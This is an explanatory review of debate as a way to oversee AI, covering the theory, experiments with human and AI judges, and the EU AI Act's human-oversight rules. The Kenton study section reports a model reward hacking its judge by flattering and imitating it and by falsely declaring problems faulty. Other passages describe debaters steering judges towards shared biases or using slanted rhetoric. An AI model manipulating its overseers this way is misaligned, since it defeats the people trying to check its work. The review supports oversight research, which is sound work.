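The method also works only for arguments that a person could, in principle, have checked from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human oracle answers some questions wrongly.

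### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting questions, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. In earlier debates of this kind, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Here, Alice has to find the mistake in Bob's estimates:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
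2. Alice splits the question into parts. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the parts.
3. Alice chooses one part and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that part in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can answer.

At each level, the scoring compares Bob's earlier estimate for a question with what his new estimates for its parts imply. At the bottom, it compares his estimate with the human answer. Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she was wrong. She can also receive a small reward at the start, and is more likely to get it if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

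Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten ranges. Bob replies that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to, so he is 90% sure that any particular range contains no factor. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If someone could check the range directly, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she would gain nothing. Bob no longer loses just because he cannot find the factor.

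Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar works against any dishonest strategy. Bob can always give probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, on average, and the computation he needs is limited relative to hers. But that limit includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts in each split. This is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. The proof also builds Bob's strategy from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows only that a good strategy exists. Developers would have to hope that training finds one.

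### When an honest argument can win

An honest Alice has a harder time under these rules because Bob can undermine a correct argument by being slightly too doubtful about many of its parts. The theorem's guarantee that she can win holds only if she knows the answers to all the parts and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, whenever the probability of error on each part is at most some small amount, the probability of error on the whole is at most ρ times that amount.

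In the paper's example, the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. The 4% bound holds for any number of studies, even if their errors are correlated.

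We can also calculate ρ for splits into three parts. If all three parts must be true, a 1% chance of error on each can produce a 3% chance of error on the whole, so ρ is 3. If all three are true but any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5, because at least two parts have to fail for the whole to fail. The difference grows with each level, because developers need to run roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> debates, where d is the number of levels, before they get a useful training signal. With five levels, this is 243 debates if every part is essential but about eight if any two of the three are enough. When every part is essential, the method is therefore no better than sending Bob to a random leaf.

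Some correct arguments have no stable version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be among them, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs instead. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose and the method may reject a true answer, but a dishonest Alice still cannot expect to profit from giving a false one.

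This guarantee is an average over many questions, so training should reward correct answers, but the judge may not identify the honest debater every time. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

### Doing without the second debater

A similar condition can make debate unnecessary. Chen and colleagues prove that a single model can convince a judge who makes only a few spot checks, provided the argument's conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human answers were wrong.

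Suppose a conclusion drawn from 243 leaves holds as long as no more than 5% of them are wrong. A liar must then answer at least 13 leaves wrongly to defend a false conclusion, and a judge who checks 60 leaves at random will find at least one of them more than 95% of the time. But if a single wrong leaf is enough to change the conclusion, 60 checks will find it only about a quarter of the time. In the full method, the judge must also make sure that the model has asked the right leaf questions.

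Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-model method works for every argument that relies on an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### How much the judge has to read

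In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge can inspect and still be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Suppose a computation consists of a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the number of an operation that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits in all: the 20-bit number that identifies the operation, the two values that went into it, and Alice's result.

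The main theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, even when the solver also gets a hint of manageable length that depends only on the length of the input. For these problems and no others, the number of bits the judge must read grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits, whatever the problem, though their theorem allows somewhat more. For example, if the judge's full check would take a trillion operations, the same method still needs only about 43 bits.

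However, bits are a poor measure of human time. Checking one logical operation takes a moment, but deciding whether a study has a methodological flaw may take a day, even if the answer is a single bit. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step and obfuscated arguments cause no difficulty. The paper leaves open how much the judge must read when the debaters have limited computing power or the debate depends on human values.

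### What the theory takes for granted about people

These results require people to answer leaf questions correctly, but not to know the answer to the original question, find the flaw in a wrong answer, or keep a long argument in mind. Where the theory allows people to disagree, it treats the share who give each answer as the truth to be predicted. The method of Chen and colleagues tolerates a small share of wrong answers, but the debate theorems do not protect against a dishonest debater who steers the debate towards questions that people consistently get wrong.

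The theory also requires a person to act as an oracle, whose answers depend only on the question and not on the time of day, the order of the questions or the persuasiveness of the debaters. The radiologists who became more pessimistic as the day went on do not meet this requirement. AI models must also be able to predict people's answers, because in most debates nobody will ask a person.

In amplification, people have to split a question into useful parts and combine the answers correctly. In debate, the debaters can do the splitting, but somebody still has to judge whether the parts support the conclusion. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to whether one statement follows from three others. The judge must be able to follow that inference without knowing what most of the words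 mean.

Judges must follow the rules even when they feel unnatural. A debater who loses on one point should lose the debate, even after making a more moving point elsewhere, and Irving and colleagues expect that judges may be tempted to decide otherwise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can also use their choice among acceptable arguments to convey other information to judges without affecting who wins.

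People also need access to the relevant facts. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

Finally, the theory assumes there is an argument whose steps a person can understand. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising over many examples, and debate is designed to check the first kind. If a model recognises something only because it has learned from millions of examples, it may have no such argument to give the judge.

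## When the judge is wrong in predictable ways

Debate is vulnerable to systematic errors, because a dishonest debater can steer towards questions that people consistently get wrong.

### Letting one debater overrule the person

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule to protect debates from such errors. It requires that there are not too many of them, but nobody has to know where they are. Irving assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. The rule works like this:

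1. Bob chooses which questions to mark. He may mark at most a fraction ε of them.
2. If the debate reaches an unmarked question, the person's answer counts.
3. If it reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice's statement is false, and Bob could defeat it if people never made mistakes. People get few enough questions wrong that Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers. Every answer in the debate is then correct, so Alice loses.

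Bob can also abuse the rule by replacing correct answers with false ones when Alice's statement is true. Irving considers debaters with unlimited computing power at an *equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing strategy. Alice can then win if and only if she has an argument that would still hold if a fraction ε of the answers were wrong.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may change the answers to 100 of them. Alice's statement is true, and her argument rests on 243 of these questions. If every answer must be right, Bob can defeat her by changing just one. If a majority is enough, he would have to change 122, which is more than he is allowed. The rule therefore keeps out false statements but also rejects true ones that have only fragile arguments. Chen and colleagues needed similar robustness for their single-model method.

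A list of marked questions could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate, then asking Cliff on each question whether to overrule the person. Developers would reset Cliff after every question so that its choices could not shift as the debate went on. They could also test it on randomly chosen questions to check that it did not mark too many. But it could be very hard for Cliff to work out in advance which questions mattered.

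The rule would work the same way if the oracle were a weaker AI model instead of a person, as long as the model was wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

### Questions that only a debater would ask

The fraction of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions we count. Irving points out that the questions people normally encounter may be very different from those trained debaters ask them. Errors that are rare in ordinary life may therefore be common in a debate.

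Suppose one ordinary question in 1,000 involves a certain kind of probability puzzle, and people nearly always get these puzzles wrong. The puzzles then cause errors on only about 0.1% of ordinary questions. But debaters who have learned to exploit this weakness might make half of all leaf questions this kind of puzzle.

If we set ε at 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can mark all of these puzzles. He can then decide half the answers in the debates, and an honest Alice will struggle to win. If we set ε at 1% of the questions in the debates, the assumption is false, because people get about half of those questions wrong.

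Developers can find out what trained debaters ask by reading their debates, but they also need to know how often people answer wrongly. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure this when many of the questions have no source of correct answers to compare with.

Irving suggested that in some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much protection developers could add while the system still made progress, but not whether that was enough.

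Dai also gave an example in which the rule seems far too generous to Bob. Suppose the oracle can tell whether any program halts, and the debate is about one program, T. The questions relevant to T are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overrule the oracle on every question relevant to T.

### What a jury can and cannot correct

Another approach is to have several people judge each debate. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed this "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy for judges' blind spots. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can make a shared bias worse.

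Suppose eleven jurors decide independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If a question triggers a bias that all the jurors share, and each juror's chance of being right falls to 30%, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time. Adding more jurors makes this worse, because majority voting favours whichever answer each juror is more likely to give. With 101 jurors, the majority would be right on fewer than one in 10,000 such questions.

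A test on a mixture of questions could hide the problem. The last row of this table assumes that one question in ten triggers the bias:

| Questions | One juror is right | Majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 92% |
| Trigger the shared bias | 30% | 8% |
| Nine ordinary for each one that triggers the bias | 66% | 84% |

On the mixture of questions, the jury looks much better than a single judge. But if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to a question that triggers the bias, the jury will be right 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge.

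The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI models. Whether a jury helps therefore depends on how similar its members' errors are on the questions debaters choose, and only experiments can show that. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists related open problems, including whether to give confident raters more weight and whether raters should discuss their judgements first.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

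*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early experiments with debate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judges could not see. In that setting, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

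Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of debate also helped weaker AI judges. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues let AI judges see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. So some of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters quoting facts the judge lacked, rather than from judges evaluating arguments better.

### Slanted arguments

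In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can change the verdict. They had AI models debate four detective stories, with one debater accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story itself, and chose between the two suspects.

In most of the debates, one side used one of four types of slanted rhetoric: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used it and sometimes the other side did, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

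On average, slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose that side. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The estimated effects of the four types of slanted rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. Each estimate was based on only a fraction of the participants, and none was statistically significant by itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that slanted rhetoric in general has an effect, but it doesn't show which types cause it.

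Liu and colleagues used only slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so slanted arguments in general may be less effective. They also made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often accused. Participants identified the culprit about half the time, no better than guessing.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the same side always spoke first in each story, and there were only four stories, so the difference may have come from the stories themselves.

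Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was slanted. Those participants chose the slanted side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the slant may have protected them, but they answered the question about slant after giving their verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges do better if they must consider the evidence and logic behind each argument before deciding. Nobody told these participants to focus on physical evidence, so the comparison does not show that such instructions would work.

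### Correcting a mistaken belief

People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to choose a false statement about how the United States regulated them. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

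Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, which tested debate, consultancy and different kinds of group decision. In the debates, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading.

In the main debate experiment, each person judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an increase that chance would rarely produce. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance, but people became more confident.

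The gain from debate looks so large partly because this group started well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, while people in the other experiments started at about 50%. After the debate, participants were right only slightly more than half the time. They were right about nine percentage points more often than people who had heard from an adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each experiment, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The results are encouraging for debate, but weak evidence that it works better than an adviser.

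Carro and colleagues also tested whether the effect carried over to a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Accuracy was highest when Carro and colleagues combined people's individual verdicts and weighted each by the person's confidence. By this measure, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

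Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could use only these high-confidence judgements and leave the other questions open, but they made up only about 28% of the total.

The debaters argued for statements chosen in advance, so they could not search, as a dishonest debater would, for the claims people were most likely to misjudge. The vote might therefore work less well against a debater who is looking for a bias the whole group shares.

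### Trusting the model under review

A reviewer often knows which answer the model prefers. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and *automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. Someone who expects a capable model to be right may therefore look mainly for reasons to agree with it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this undermines oversight.

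Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. But Recchia and colleagues found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly, and they did best when they sent none.

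One explanation is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier examples, knows 30 of the answers and guesses the others, so alone she gets about 47 right. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not Ruth knows the answer. If Ruth answers her 30 questions and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 72 right. That is more than she or the model would get alone, but she hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer herself.

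This strategy works only if Ruth knows things the model does not. If a later model answers 90 questions correctly, including all 30 that Ruth knows, she can no longer improve on its answers this way. Early successes may therefore have depended on a temporary gap in the models' knowledge. Recchia and colleagues suggest this only for the factual test. In another test, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, so they could not rely only on what they already knew.

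Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants would know the answers. In each experiment, the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first, 192 people answered four questions each. Alone, they were right about 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse than the model's 75%. People who also read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

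The extended version of the study by Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They also read 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. A model that made consistent false claims would be harder to catch this way.

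People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the model's answers and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. This group was right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Accepting every answer from the model would have given 75%.

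Doing research also made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. So searching for evidence could expose an invented reference, but it may instead reassure a reviewer who starts out believing the model.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern simple methods and offer little evidence about scalable oversight in general, including debates with several turns. The results still provide a useful standard for other experiments, which is that a method should help people do better than they would either alone or by accepting the model's answer every time. Recchia and colleagues suggest that, ideally, a judge would have no prior opinion and not know which side of a debate the model prefers.

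### When the judge is a weaker model

Carro and colleagues also gave their questions and debates to AI judges less capable than the debaters. When they did not tell the models what to believe, the results varied widely:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

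Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the stronger ones had little room to improve. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false view of each topic. When told to hold a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% after. But the instructions also told it to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a persistent belief.

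Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than smaller ones. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that was the only one with the correct answer abandoned it during discussion 26% of the time. A judge that was the only one with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 19% and 26%.

Discussion also raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical judges got slightly worse. This fits Voudouris's warning about shared bias. However, Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so we cannot tell whether the variety of models or of backgrounds explains the difference.

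In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second instance of the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so the critic had no hidden text to quote.

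Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, scoring judges with equal weight on recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points for three pairs, compared with hearing only from the proposer, and made no significant difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

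In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

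Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, a judge who repeats a critic's objection without checking it makes much the same mistake as a person who accepts a model's answer because the model is usually right.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. The long exchanges in debate theory may therefore be unnecessary for problems like these, where a judge can check a specific objection directly.

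### Training a model against its judge

In the experiments described so far, nobody trained the debaters to persuade the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers do. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers train a model to produce answers that an AI judge approves. *Reward hacking* is gaining more approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, and it results from the optimisation pressure described earlier.

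Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where those answers replaced the judge.

When the model faced the judge alone, its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to declare problems faulty, use an authoritative tone and insert comments that imitated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such imitation. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

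In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not collapse. Average accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The stability matters more than the small gain of two percentage points, because developers who do not know the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

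But debate did not remove the judge's weaknesses. In early trials with no limit on length, the critic learned to write long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critics to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

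In another experiment, they weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. Letting the first debater reply in an extra round then improved both the judge's reliability and the model's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train the debaters. The benefit may depend on training, or on how weak the judge is.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether an honest critic could learn to persuade the judge. The critic learned to identify correct and incorrect solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Knowing the right answer was not enough to persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This casts doubt on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

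### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Human and AI judges share some weaknesses. Both may trust a source instead of checking it. People did this with the model in the experiments of Recchia and colleagues, and some AI judges did it with critics. Length can sway an AI judge and may sway people too, although the evidence from Liu and colleagues for this effect in people is inconclusive. These experiments give no reason to assume that the tricks that work on a model will fail on a human judge.

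The slanted debates suggest that human and AI judges share some of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and on average these moved human verdicts in the same direction. But the experiment left out slanted debates that influenced no AI judge. Those might have influenced people just as much, so we cannot tell how closely the two kinds of judge agree.

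Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy but not that of most models. After the debates, people were still less accurate than GPT-5.2, which was right 90.4% of the time compared with their 57.6%. The models' advantage probably came from already knowing the facts, which would not help with a question nobody has yet answered. The ability to learn from a debate may matter more than prior knowledge on such questions, but these experiments did not include any.

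Even a less accurate human judge could improve a panel of models by catching mistakes the models miss, but the average scores cannot show how often that would happen. To find out, researchers would need to give people and models the same debates and count how often both choose the same wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues tried one combination, in which a person discussed each debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. People's accuracy was 54.3% before the discussion and 57.1% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Because each model had to defend an assigned side, the study tested whether more argument helps a person, not whether a person can catch the models' errors.

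None of the experiments with people trained debaters to exploit human judges. Training debaters directly against people would take an enormous number of human verdicts. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge gave eight verdicts on every attempt. Developers who wanted human judgement in this kind of training would probably have to use a model that imitates it. Debaters could then exploit any systematic human errors the model copied, as well as any mistakes of its own.

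## Human oversight required by law

Experiments like these test whether people can oversee AI systems, but many laws already rest on the assumption that they can. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess credit.

### What Article 14 requires

Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse.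 Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify steps for the deployer to take.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
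- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. A clinician makes an error of omission by overlooking bleeding on a head scan because the AI tool did not mark it, and an error of commission by treating a healthy patient because the tool marked the scan, despite evidence to the contrary.

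Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness may not be enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

The article also sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to test compliance, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. Finding out whether people press a stop button when they should takes an experiment, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

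### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, both people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

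As with a jury, how much a second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose a system this poor produces 1,000 matches, of which 960 are false. Suppose also that each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones:

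| Checkers | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 96 | 36 | 73% |
| Two people with unrelated mistakes | about 10 | about 32 | 23% |
| Two people with the same mistakes | 96 | 36 | 73% |

Checking separately stops one person from copying the other, but it does not make their mistakes independent. Two strangers who look alike to one officer will probably look alike to another. Both officers also know the software has declared a match. In a London study that Green cites, police judged the software's matches correct three times as often as they were.

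A second checker may also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found that if two overseers were designated, neither might be clearly responsible.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to someone being detained.

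### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

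Systems on the market before these dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

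The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them (Article 22, as adopted in 2016). Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, concerns how companies design and supply a system. Read literally, Article 22 does not apply if an official approves each decision, even carelessly. European data protection authorities therefore advised that human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

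### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Oversight here means a person's judgement about a particular output, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score.

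Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight that laws require. They struggle to tell how accurate an algorithm's predictions are, so they reject good advice and follow bad advice. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which puts more people in jail. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The increase in detention alone does not prove that the judges were wrong, because they may consider facts that the score leaves out. The racial difference is more troubling, since overrides are supposed to correct an algorithm's biases.

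The evidence is mixed. Green mentions child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Still, checking an algorithm's predictions is likely to be hard. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Anyone can check proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, but no similar test shows whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Green considers judging such a prediction harder than making one.

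Green also objects that these rules can protect faulty systems. If officials believe a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, they can blame the person. After a false facial recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use or sell an inaccurate system.

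A 2016 Wisconsin case shows a contradiction in what courts ask of overseers. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green points out, a score that never changes a sentence is useless.

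Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it. Green does not conclude that governments should remove people and let algorithms decide. The evidence would come from experiments, usually with members of the public first and then with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Green found no existing policy that required such experiments before deployment.

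This proposal is persuasive because it makes sense even if oversight sometimes works. It only requires anyone who relies on oversight as a safeguard to show that it works.

### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, carried out the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned in the opening section. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. A positive number means that people working with AI did better than the alternative:

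| People with AI compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| People or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments on classifying pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right about the birds 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

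In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many oversight rules require. If an organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, the closer comparison is the fake-review task, where the person made the result worse. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so it probably outperforms people on more of these tasks now.

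Where the law rules out full automation, the fair comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and the AI helped on average.

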